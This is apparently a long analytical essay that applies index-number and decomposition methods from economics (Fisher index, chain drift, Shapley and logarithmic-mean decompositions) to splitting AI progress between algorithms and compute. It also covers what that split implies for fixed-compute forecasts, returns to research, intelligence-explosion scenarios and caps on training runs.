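The Laspeyres index gives the effect of prices if they change before quantities, and the Paasche index gives their effect if they change after. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, so its logarithm is the average of the logarithmic price effects over both orders, which is the Shapley value of prices. In AI, the level of compute at which researchers compare two methods corresponds to the basket of goods.

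Economists choose among such formulas partly by testing them. The time reversal test requires that an index from the old period to the new, multiplied by the index from the new period back to the old, equal 1. The Laspeyres index fails because it is 1.60 going forward and 100/120, or 0.83, going back, which gives a product of 1.33. Diewert and Shimizu (2025) report in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* that the Dutch economist Pierson was so upset in 1896 by how many common formulas failed this test that he proposed giving up index numbers altogether. The Fisher index passes it, and is the only formula that passes all 21 tests Diewert and Shimizu list.

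### Chains that do not return to their starting point

It fails a twenty-second, the circularity test, which is the economists' name for transitivity:

P(0 to 2) = P(0 to 1) × P(1 to 2).

A direct index compares two periods without using data from the time between them, while a chained index multiplies the changes over shorter steps. Statistical agencies chain their indices to keep the basket of goods up to date, since a direct index may rely on a basket that people no longer buy.

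The Laspeyres and Paasche indices fail the test as well. An index with one fixed basket for every comparison passes, and so does the Jevons index, a geometric mean of the price ratios that gives every product equal weight. Diewert and Shimizu show why so few indices pass. If an index is circular, the change from period 1 to period 2 must equal the change from some fixed reference period to period 2, divided by the change from that reference period to period 1. Apart from the fixed reference, each of those two numbers depends on only one period's prices and quantities. But if prices are the same in periods 1 and 2, the index must equal 1 whatever people bought, so the quantities cannot affect either number. If the units of measurement must also make no difference, the only formulas left are products of prices raised to constant powers.

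Circularity therefore requires weights that never change. Irving Fisher, after whom the index is named, did not think circularity justified fixed weights, because a comparison of 1913 with 1914 needs different weights from a comparison of 1913 with 1915. Language-model researchers face the same trade-off. Comparing the LSTM and the two Transformers at one fixed loss made their gains multiply correctly, but the total varied 200-fold depending on the loss chosen.

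Chain drift is the gap that opens between a chained index and a direct one. It is easiest to see in a loop, where everything ends as it began. In this example, coffee goes on sale at half price, shoppers stock up, and for a while afterward they buy less than usual:

| Period | Coffee price | Coffee bought | Tea price | Tea bought | Fisher index from the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
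| Before the sale | $1.00 | 50 | $1.00 | 50 | – |
| Sale | $0.50 | 200 | $1.00 | 50 | 0.671 |
| Just after | $1.00 | 10 | $1.00 | 50 | 1.348 |
| Back to normal | $1.00 | 50 | $1.00 | 50 | 1.000 |

The three links multiply to 0.905, so the chained index has fallen by almost 10 percent even though every price and quantity has returned to its starting value. This happens because shoppers with full cupboards buy little coffee, which gives the return to full price less weight than the sale had. A chained Laspeyres index would end the same loop at 1.25, an apparent price rise of 25 percent.

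Drift can also be large in official data. In *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, Cage, Williams and Church (2021) used the prices behind the US consumer price index from December 1999 to December 2017. Their main formula, the Törnqvist index, averages the logarithms of price changes and weights each product by the mean of its old and new shares of spending. For fresh fruit, prices fell by 24 percent in the chained version and rose by 37 percent in the direct version.

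The two versions were much closer in most categories, differing by no more than 5 percent after 18 years in 74 percent of them. For the index of all items, chaining added only about 0.11 percent a year, but the estimated drift depended on the starting month. A direct comparison from December 1999 implied total drift of nearly 5 percent, while one from January 2000 implied 0.2 percent.

Shorter links are no cure. The French economist François Divisia took them to their limit with an index in continuous time:

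ln(P at the end / P at the start) = ∫ Σ sᵢ d ln pᵢ

Here sᵢ is product i's share of spending at each moment. The weights are always current, but the result depends on the whole path that prices and spending follow. If prices change and then return to their starting levels, the index may not return to 1 if spending shares differ on the way back. In the American data, Cage and colleagues found that drift shrank when they updated the weights less often.

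One remedy is to compare two periods through every other period in the data and take the geometric mean of the results. The resulting index is transitive, but each new month of data changes the figures for earlier months. Similarly, in a table of AI models built this way, adding next year's model could change the measured gain between two old ones.

For the three language-model designs, Fisher's simpler average already removes nearly all of the inconsistency. When the older method in each comparison had 10²² FLOP, the gains from the LSTM to the historical Transformer and from there to the modern Transformer multiplied to 427, while the direct comparison gave 339. Going out in two steps and back in one would therefore give 1.26 instead of 1. When the newer method had that budget instead, the figures were 2,583 and 3,249. The geometric mean of the two conventions is about 1,050 by steps and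 1,049 directly. Other curves may not match this closely, and the average reduces two gains that differ almost tenfold to a single figure.

### Twenty-four orders for one economy

If n factors change, there are n! orders to average (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and none is better justified than the others. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, argued that economists knew this but had largely neglected how much the choice of order could matter.

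They studied labor costs in 214 sectors of the Dutch economy in 1986 and 1992. A sector's labor cost depends on four factors:

labor cost = u × L × B × f

The factor u is labor cost per unit of output, and L is how much output each sector must produce, directly and through its customers, to meet final demand. B is the mix of products that final buyers want, and f is the total they spend. The four factors can be changed in 24 orders, but each factor's contribution has at most eight different values, because it depends only on which other factors have already changed.

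de Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, reprints the range of results for ten sectors. Among firms that gave economic advice, labor costs rose by 166 percent. As shares of that increase, the contributions were:

| Factor | Lowest of 24 | Average | Highest of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor cost per unit | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Technology | 44% | 51% | 58% |
| Mix of final demand | 20% | 23% | 27% |
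| Level of final demand | 16% | 25% | 34% |

An arbitrary choice of order could double or halve the estimated importance of final demand. The estimates varied more in sectors that grew faster. In the five fastest-growing sectors, whose labor costs more than doubled, the highest estimate for the level of final demand was between 1.7 and 2.1 times the lowest. In the other five, which grew by 32 to 58 percent, the ratio was about 1.2. An interaction is a product of changes, so it becomes more important as the changes grow. It may therefore matter even more for AI, where training compute changes by factors of thousands or millions.

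Economists often avoid calculating every order by averaging two opposite ones, such as u, L, B, f and f, B, L, u. Dietzenbacher and Los found this average "remarkably close" to the average of all 24. Any error comes from interactions among three or more factors, because when only two factors interact, each comes after the other in one of the two orders and so receives half of their interaction. In the image-recognition example, with algorithms, compute and data, averaging any pair of opposite orders attributes between 13.3 and 13.5 points of accuracy to algorithms, compared with 13.4 for the average of all six orders.

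Dietzenbacher and Los were less happy with another common shortcut, which multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the old and new values of the others. It left almost nothing unexplained in the Dutch data, but a small remainder doesn't show how much the results differ across the 24 orders. They concluded that the method merely hides the problem.

### Four ways to treat the joint effect

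With two factors, four outcomes are enough to compare the main remedies: v₀₀ (old method, old compute), v₁₀ (new method, old compute), v₀₁ (old method, new compute), and v₁₁ (new method, new compute).

Averaging over orders gives the method

½(v₁₀ − v₀₀) + ½(v₁₁ − v₀₁).

In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, Shorrocks (2013) built a general framework on this rule, the Shapley value, which Erdil and Besiroglu applied to image networks. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this rule has in combination. The contributions add up to the whole change, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome is assigned zero, and a factor's contribution to a sum of outcomes equals the sum of its contributions to each outcome.

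The price is that a share need not correspond to any change that someone could make. In one of Audoly and colleagues' examples, the outcome is

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃.

The rule assigns half of the last term to X₃, even though X₃ does nothing unless X₂ is present. It would likewise credit a training method that is useless on a small budget with half of the gain that the method and a large budget produce together. Applying the rule also requires knowing the outcome for every combination of factors, and ten factors have 1,024 combinations.

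The second remedy reports the interaction separately:

v₁₁ − v₀₀ = (v₁₀ − v₀₀) + (v₀₁ − v₀₀) + (v₁₁ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₀₀).

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa used decompositions of this kind to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. In the 1970s the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied a similar method to wage gaps. If X stands for workers' characteristics, β for the pay that each characteristic earns, and Δ for the difference between group A and group B, the gap in average pay is

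ΔX × β_B + X_B × Δβ + ΔX × Δβ.

The last term is the interaction. (Both methods also have versions that share it out.)

Leaving the interaction separate shows what neither factor achieved alone, but it no longer divides the whole gain between the two factors, and the result still depends on the base. In this report's first example, where errors fell from 40 to 10 percent, using the old system as the base gives 10 points to the method, 12 to compute and 8 to the interaction. Using the new system as the base gives 18 points to the method, 20 to compute and −8 to the interaction. The number of interactions also grows quickly as factors are added, reaching 11 with four factors.

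Logarithmic-mean methods avoid an interaction term when the outcome is a product. They use a special average of the old and new values:

M(y₁, y₀) = (y₁ − y₀) / ln(y₁/y₀)

If y is the product of several factors, the contribution of factor x is M(y₁, y₀) × ln(x₁/x₀). The contributions add up exactly to the change in y, reversing time only changes their signs, and there is no need to average over n! orders. The statistician J. K. Montgomery proposed this decomposition in 1929. The energy researcher B. W. Ang and his colleagues later derived it in a different way and called it the logarithmic mean Divisia index.

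When the hypothetical method that multiplies effective compute by five is combined with 100 times the compute, the method's share of the fall in loss is 32 percent in one order and 21 percent in the other. The logarithmic mean gives 26 percent, which matches the method's share of the growth in effective compute. This works because the method's gain is the same at every scale. If the gain depends on scale, the outcome is not a product of a method factor and a compute factor.

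Zeros and changes of sign also cause problems because the formula takes logarithms. Analysts can replace zeros with tiny positive numbers, but this doesn't work for a value that moves from positive to negative. De Boer had to spread changes in stocks across other items in the Dutch data for this reason.

The fourth remedy changes all the factors together in small steps and adds up each one's effect along the way. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory behind it. If f is the outcome and the factors move in a straight line from x₀ to x₁, the contribution of factor i is

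(xᵢ₁ − xᵢ₀) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

These contributions also add up to the whole change, and no factor comes first or last. The logarithmic mean gives the same result as a path along which every factor grows at a constant percentage rate. However, the results of a path method depend on the path chosen, and the method requires a value for the outcome at every point on the path between the old system and the new one.

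### One compute factor or four doublings

All of these rules apply only after someone has decided what counts as one factor. Suppose effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, chip speed, the number of chips developers pay for, and training time. If each doubles, effective compute rises from 1 to 16.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles and compute grows eightfold, effective compute rises from 1 to 16. When compute counts as a single factor, algorithms add 1 unit if they change first and 8 if they change last. The average, which is their Shapley value, is 4.5 of the 15 units gained, or 30 percent. When speed, spending and time count as separate factors that each double, all four factors are the same size and play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 25 percent. Splitting compute into its parts therefore lowers algorithms' share by five percentage points, even though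 the efficiency gain is the same.

The effect can be much larger. If a result appeared only after all four changes, algorithms would receive 50 percent of the credit under the first grouping and 25 percent under the second.

In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a two-stage version of the Shapley value for grouped factors. Here it first divides the change between algorithms and compute, then divides compute's share among its parts. Algorithms keep their 30 percent, and speed, spending and time get 23.3 percent each. But the analyst must still justify the groups. Grouping doesn't affect algorithms' share in this example if the change is measured in logarithms, because algorithms contribute one of the four doublings however the other factors are grouped. The logarithmic mean also gives algorithms 25 percent under both groupings.

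Economists' experience suggests that such decisions can matter more than the averaging rule. In seven of the ten Dutch sectors, de Boer found that the logarithmic mean came very close to the average of the 24 orders. In wholesale trade, however, the results depended on how he classified trade and transport margins, the part of a price that pays for selling and moving goods. Technology's estimated contribution was 625 under one classification and 244 under the other, while the 24 orders ranged only from 388 to 614.

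According to Jensen in *Sense and sensitivity of structural decomposition analysis*, Dietzenbacher and Los also tested the level of aggregation. Jensen, who relied on these methods in work on energy use and carbon emissions at Statistics Denmark, writes that choices made before the calculation can affect its results and probably even the conclusions. In AI, a similar choice is whether to count better training data as algorithmic progress, as compute or as a separate factor.

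### The rules applied to four losses

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer make it possible to try the rules on one set of numbers. The shares below do not appear in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. They are new arithmetic on the paper's rounded coefficients, which give these reducible losses:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

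Changing both the design and the budget lowers reducible loss from 3.36 to 0.78. The algorithm's share of that improvement is:

| Rule | Logarithm of reducible loss | Loss points |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm changed first | 12% | 22% |
| Algorithm changed last | 37% | 21–22% |
| Average over both orders | 25% | 22% |
| Interaction kept separate | 12%, with 24% for the interaction | 22%, with almost none for the interaction |
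| Path with equal steps in log compute | 25% | 24% |
| Path with equal steps in FLOP | 35% | 22% |

When progress is measured by the logarithm of loss, the algorithm's share is three times as large if the algorithm changes after compute rather than before it, because the Transformer's proportional advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The Transformer's loss is 17 percent lower at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 42 percent lower at 10²² FLOP. Measuring progress in effective compute gives the same logarithmic shares, whether the LSTM or the Transformer is the reference, because both designs' loss curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes.

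In loss points, the order hardly matters, but only because the gap between the two designs is about 0.56 at both the old and new budgets. Between those budgets, the gap widens to 0.65, near 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then narrows as both curves flatten. If the new budget were 10¹⁹ FLOP, the algorithm would account for 30 percent of the improvement when changed first and 34 percent when changed last. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would account for 19 percent when changed first and 15 percent when changed last. An analyst who saw only the original four losses might wrongly conclude that using loss points removes the effect of order.

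Splitting compute into several factors barely changes the algorithm's Shapley share for these losses. Suppose that faster chips, more spending and longer runs each contributed a factor of 100 to the millionfold increase in compute. Treating them as three factors instead of one raises the algorithm's share from 22 to 23 percent when measured in loss points. When measured in logarithms, the share stays at 25 percent, because the algorithm's advantage rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and so its interactions with the parts of compute are only pairwise.

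The logarithmic mean is missing from the table because reducible loss, A × C^(−α), isn't a product of one factor for the design and another for compute. The design changes both A and α. An analyst could apply the logarithmic mean to the product α × ln C instead, but the answer would then depend on the unit of compute. The algorithm's share is 25 percent if C counts single operations and 22 percent if it counts them in units of 10¹⁵. One of the oldest tests economists use for a price index is that it must not change when the units do, such as when shops switch from pounds to kilograms.

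The path rule has a different weakness, which is that it needs a continuous path, and although compute can rise gradually, nothing exists halfway between an LSTM and a Transformer. The table's last two rows fill the gap by blending the two designs' losses, or the logarithms of their losses, in changing proportions. The rows differ only in how compute grows along the path. If it grows in equal steps of FLOP, nearly the whole path lies close to 10²² FLOP, where the Transformer's proportional advantage is largest, and the algorithm's logarithmic share rises from 25 to 35 percent. Neither path describes anything that happened. A formula in which efficiency improves smoothly with the date, such as that of Ho and colleagues, does provide a continuous path, but the formula assumes this smoothness, which inventions themselves don't have.

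Averaging over orders and keeping the interaction separate transfer more easily, since they need only the four outcomes. But one of those outcomes requires an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, which nobody has trained. Its loss of 1.33 is extrapolated from runs tens of thousands of times smaller, and the algorithm's share when it changes last depends directly on this estimate. If the true loss were 1.20, that share would fall from 37 to 30 percent and the average over orders would fall to 21 percent. If it were 1.50, they would rise to 45 and 29 percent. The algorithm's share when it changes first would stay at 12 percent in both cases, because both losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP lie within the range of the experiments.

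Some combinations of factors may be impossible. In later work on the Dutch economy, Dietzenbacher and Los examined factors that cannot change unless another factor changes correspondingly, and found that treating them as independent may bias a decomposition. The 64-bit solvers that could not run on a Pentium III are an extreme case in computing, and a training recipe that becomes unstable on a large budget would be another. Averaging over orders still requires a number for the impossible combination, so the analyst has to invent one, leave out the orders that pass through it, or treat the dependent factors as a single factor.

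## Forecasts in which training compute stops growing

A forecast in which training compute stays fixed depends on how much algorithms improve at one budget, after all the growth in compute has happened, so averaging over orders is the wrong rule for it. Forecasters might hold compute fixed to model a legal cap on training runs, a shortage of chips or power, or a scenario in which automated researchers improve AI software much faster than anyone can build data centers. In each case, they have to remove the gains that came from rising compute before they extrapolate past progress.

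### Two doubling times from the same inventions

Tillman, in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, calculated efficiency gains with and without compute growth, using an earlier version of the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues made by comparing LSTMs with Transformers. With compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. The same inventions raised efficiency only 155-fold when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a doubling about every 13 months.

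Neither figure is the rate of algorithmic progress. The first combines the inventions with the growth in compute that made them more valuable, so a different history of spending would have produced a different number. The second applies only at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The fitted curves from the later version of the study give a doubling time for any fixed budget. The table multiplies the historical Transformer's gain over the LSTM by the study's factor of 2.6 for other improvements, and spreads the result over the same eight years:

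| Fixed budget in FLOP | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 36 | 19 months |
| 10¹⁸ | 160 | 13 months |
| 10²⁰ | 740 | 10 months |
| 10²² | 3,300 | 8 months |
| 10²⁴ | 15,000 | 7 months |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of about 62 in the 160-fold gain, or 81 percent in logarithms. The other improvements alone would double efficiency only about every six years. A forecaster who extends the 13-month doubling time into a future with fixed compute therefore assumes that researchers will make another discovery as important as the Transformer about every eight years.

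If training compute stopped growing, the Transformer would contribute nothing further to progress, because its advantage over the LSTM grows only when compute does. If a shortage slowed compute growth from 4.2-fold to twofold a year, that advantage would rise 26 percent a year instead of about 60 percent.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this dependence. Forecasters usually assume that capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T. Suppose instead that

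C = min(A, T) × T,

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further does nothing. If A is already 1,000 and T grows from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who calculates A as C/T would then record a tenfold algorithmic gain, although the algorithms had not changed.

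The LSTM experiments used budgets far below those of leading models, so Cunningham and colleagues overstate the case for those models when they say the experiments "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong.

### The returns to research

Scale dependence matters most for the idea of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Whether this could happen depends partly on the returns to research, usually written r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2ʳ.

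The threshold is 1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research takes as long as the last. If r is 2, each takes half as long. If r is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. (This assumes that gains in training efficiency also make models cheaper to run, which isn't always true.)

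When progress is steady, r can be estimated from two growth rates:

r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort).

Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year for both, so r is 1. The 3x for efficiency is the estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024. The 3x for research effort comes from growth in staff and in the compute that companies use for experiments. But if some of the measured efficiency gain came from rising training compute, only the rest belongs in the numerator:

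| Measured gain per year | Part due to rising compute, in logarithms | Gain left for research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | none | 3x | 1.0 |
| 3x | half | 1.7x | 0.5 |
| 10x | none | 10x | 2.1 |
| 10x | half | 3.2x | 1.05 |
| 10x | three quarters | 1.8x | 0.5 |

Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives reasons to move in both directions in this table. His best guess is that efficiency grows 10x a year, so he thinks estimates of r based on 3x are too low. He expects the correction to raise r "several-fold", but because r depends on logarithms, the formula only about doubles it. He also thinks the same estimates are too high, because they credit research with gains that came from training the same few designs on larger budgets. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to believe, though he doesn't rule it out.

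Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a similar view of this one problem. It argues that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast at constant training compute, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" a software-driven explosion. Tillman's two doubling times imply almost exactly that slowdown.

For many published estimates of r, halving the value changes whether AI progress would speed up or slow down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way. Halving the range gives 0.6 to 0.95, and progress would slow down instead.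 However, the halving comes from one study of language models and may not apply to all three subfields.

The attribution also affects forecasts that don't assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much a more capable model adds to research effort and by how much algorithmic efficiency adds to capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. With r at 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. They estimate that recent models have added at most about 9 percent per point, too little to meet that condition.

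With r at 2.1, the required increase falls to 7 percent and the condition could hold. If half of the faster progress came from rising compute, the required increase would return to about 15 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on how much past progress the forecaster attributes to compute, and also on the figure used for research growth. If research effort had grown 2x a year instead of 3x, every value of r in the table would be about 60 percent higher.

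The results of Tadepalli's simulations depend heavily on the same uncertain number, the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of all the simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest progress and 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. However, the model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so these results leave out any limit from fixed training compute.

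### How progress might continue at fixed compute

Slow past progress at constant compute doesn't prove that future progress will be slow. Ho says researchers might get around the compute limit by finding either a method with a much steeper scaling curve that already improves results at the current compute budget, or many methods that help equally at every scale. He suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. Someone who expects millions of automated researchers can reply that human researchers' failure to find such methods is weak evidence about what automated ones would find.

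Gains from better data might also depend less on compute. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data explain this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. He suggests that automated researchers might make rapid progress just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are scored tasks that a model practices on.

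The evidence on data is mixed. Tillman cites a study in which filtering training text helped small models but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. Forethought's work on data bottlenecks argues that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the quality of the best human work, and that AI systems must create better examples themselves to go beyond it. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not prevent acceleration, because it makes every later step harder by about the same proportion.

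Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the current reasoning models, may also depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. Tillman thinks this method probably depends strongly on scale but says there is no conclusive evidence.

Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely at a larger fixed budget. In Tillman's picture, each increase in compute opens a new pool of methods that would not have worked before. If developers scaled up from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, automated researchers could search unexplored pools, and past progress would be a poor guide to what those pools contain. Forecasters can use this argument to justify more uncertainty, but not to choose a particular rate of progress.

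### What counts as progress in language models

The remaining rate at fixed compute also depends on which kinds of improvement a forecaster counts. Steve Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts them into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizers | The Transformer, then probably less than 10x since 2018 |
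| Longer context windows | Ways to process long texts with less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | 3x to 20x on one setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but no figure |
| Changes not measured as efficiency | Training on human feedback, long reasoning | Important, but no figure |

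A gain of less than 10x since 2018 works out to about 30 percent a year. If research effort tripled every year, r for the first category alone would be about 0.24.

Byrnes thinks some claims of faster progress count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then write better code that brings utilization back to 60 percent. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more compute at the same utilization. Multiplying the 1.5-fold gain by the growth in compute would overstate total progress. If compute stopped growing, engineers would also have fewer of these losses to recover.

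As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a project by Karpathy that matches GPT-2's results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests a breakdown of this roughly 600-fold saving, using factors guessed to fit the total rather than measured: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from data.

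The example still counts against the most pessimistic reading of Tillman's figures. Without the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a doubling about every 13 months, and both models are Transformers. Larger training budgets cannot explain it, because the compute needed to reach the same performance fell. Cunningham and colleagues give a larger figure, a 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, which they attribute to algorithms. Training time can also fall because code runs faster, so neither figure is a pure count of saved operations. Both figures are also for performance well below that of current leading models.

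A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that open data contradicted his account. Published models had used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak speed since 2019, so optimizations could not have contributed the 20x that an earlier version of the post allowed. The commenter also listed many methods in the DeepSeek and Kimi models that the LSTM study had not tested, including the optimizer Muon, which the commenter valued at about 2x. Finally, the commenter compared three model families trained without distillation and found that Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute.

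Byrnes accepted the utilization figures and revised his post. He didn't accept that Gopher's lead came from algorithms, because DeepMind had trained it on about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so the comparison shows a large difference between developers but no progress over time. One of the researchers behind the LSTM study replied that it covered only 2012 to 2023 and deliberately left out Muon, long context and reinforcement learning. The omitted methods therefore don't refute its account of that period, but they make the study a poor basis for estimating progress after 2023.

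Another commenter objected to the boundary between algorithms and data. Reinforcement learning tasks are useless as training data until someone invents a method that can learn from them, and the method can't work without the tasks. Their joint gain is an interaction, so whether all of it is assigned to Byrnes's data category or to algorithms depends on which is counted first.

Byrnes also proposes that models have become cheaper to run mainly because developers distill ever-better large models into small ones. A 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a better large model might match an earlier 100-billion-parameter model. If he is right, falling prices depend partly on growth in training compute. Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency comes from those prices, so it might be too high for a world in which the largest models stop growing.

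### Effective compute in an economic model

Many forecasts set these differences aside and use effective compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, multiplies physical compute by a single number, S, for software efficiency. S grows according to

yearly growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. When growth is steady, λ/φ equals the returns to research, with effort measured by spending.

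Training compute does not appear in this formula, so if a user stops the growth of physical compute but keeps the same research spending, software still improves at the same rate until it approaches a limit set in the model. In the extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, this software improvement might have no effect on capability.

Epoch AI defends the simplification by arguing, based on scaling laws and earlier measurements of algorithmic progress, that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for better software. Economists can also use a single measure to connect investment to automation without modeling every invention. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how improvements vary with scale.

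This defense is reasonable when compute and software keep growing together, as they did in the data. The forecaster then needs only their combined growth, so an error in the split makes little difference. The defense is weaker for a forecast in which one stops growing and the other continues, because the historical data don't show what S would have done alone.

### Caps on training runs

Tillman applies the argument to a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal concludes that governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, after 4.2 years a run at the cap would match a run 100 times larger that used today's methods. If progress at fixed compute were half as fast on a log scale, this would take 8.4 years. The cap would then remain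 effective for longer than its supporters assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

How much longer is uncertain. Gains that existing methods provide at 10²⁴ FLOP would remain under the cap, and better data or post-training could add to them if those methods work at that scale. Estimates of catch-up progress are also a poor guide, because they include small models that learned from larger ones. If everyone obeyed the cap, there would be no new models above 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from.

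A proposal called AI 2040 would do the opposite, slowing algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. This looks harder, and Tillman doubts that it could work, because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as budgets grow. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers would be unlikely to overlook it.
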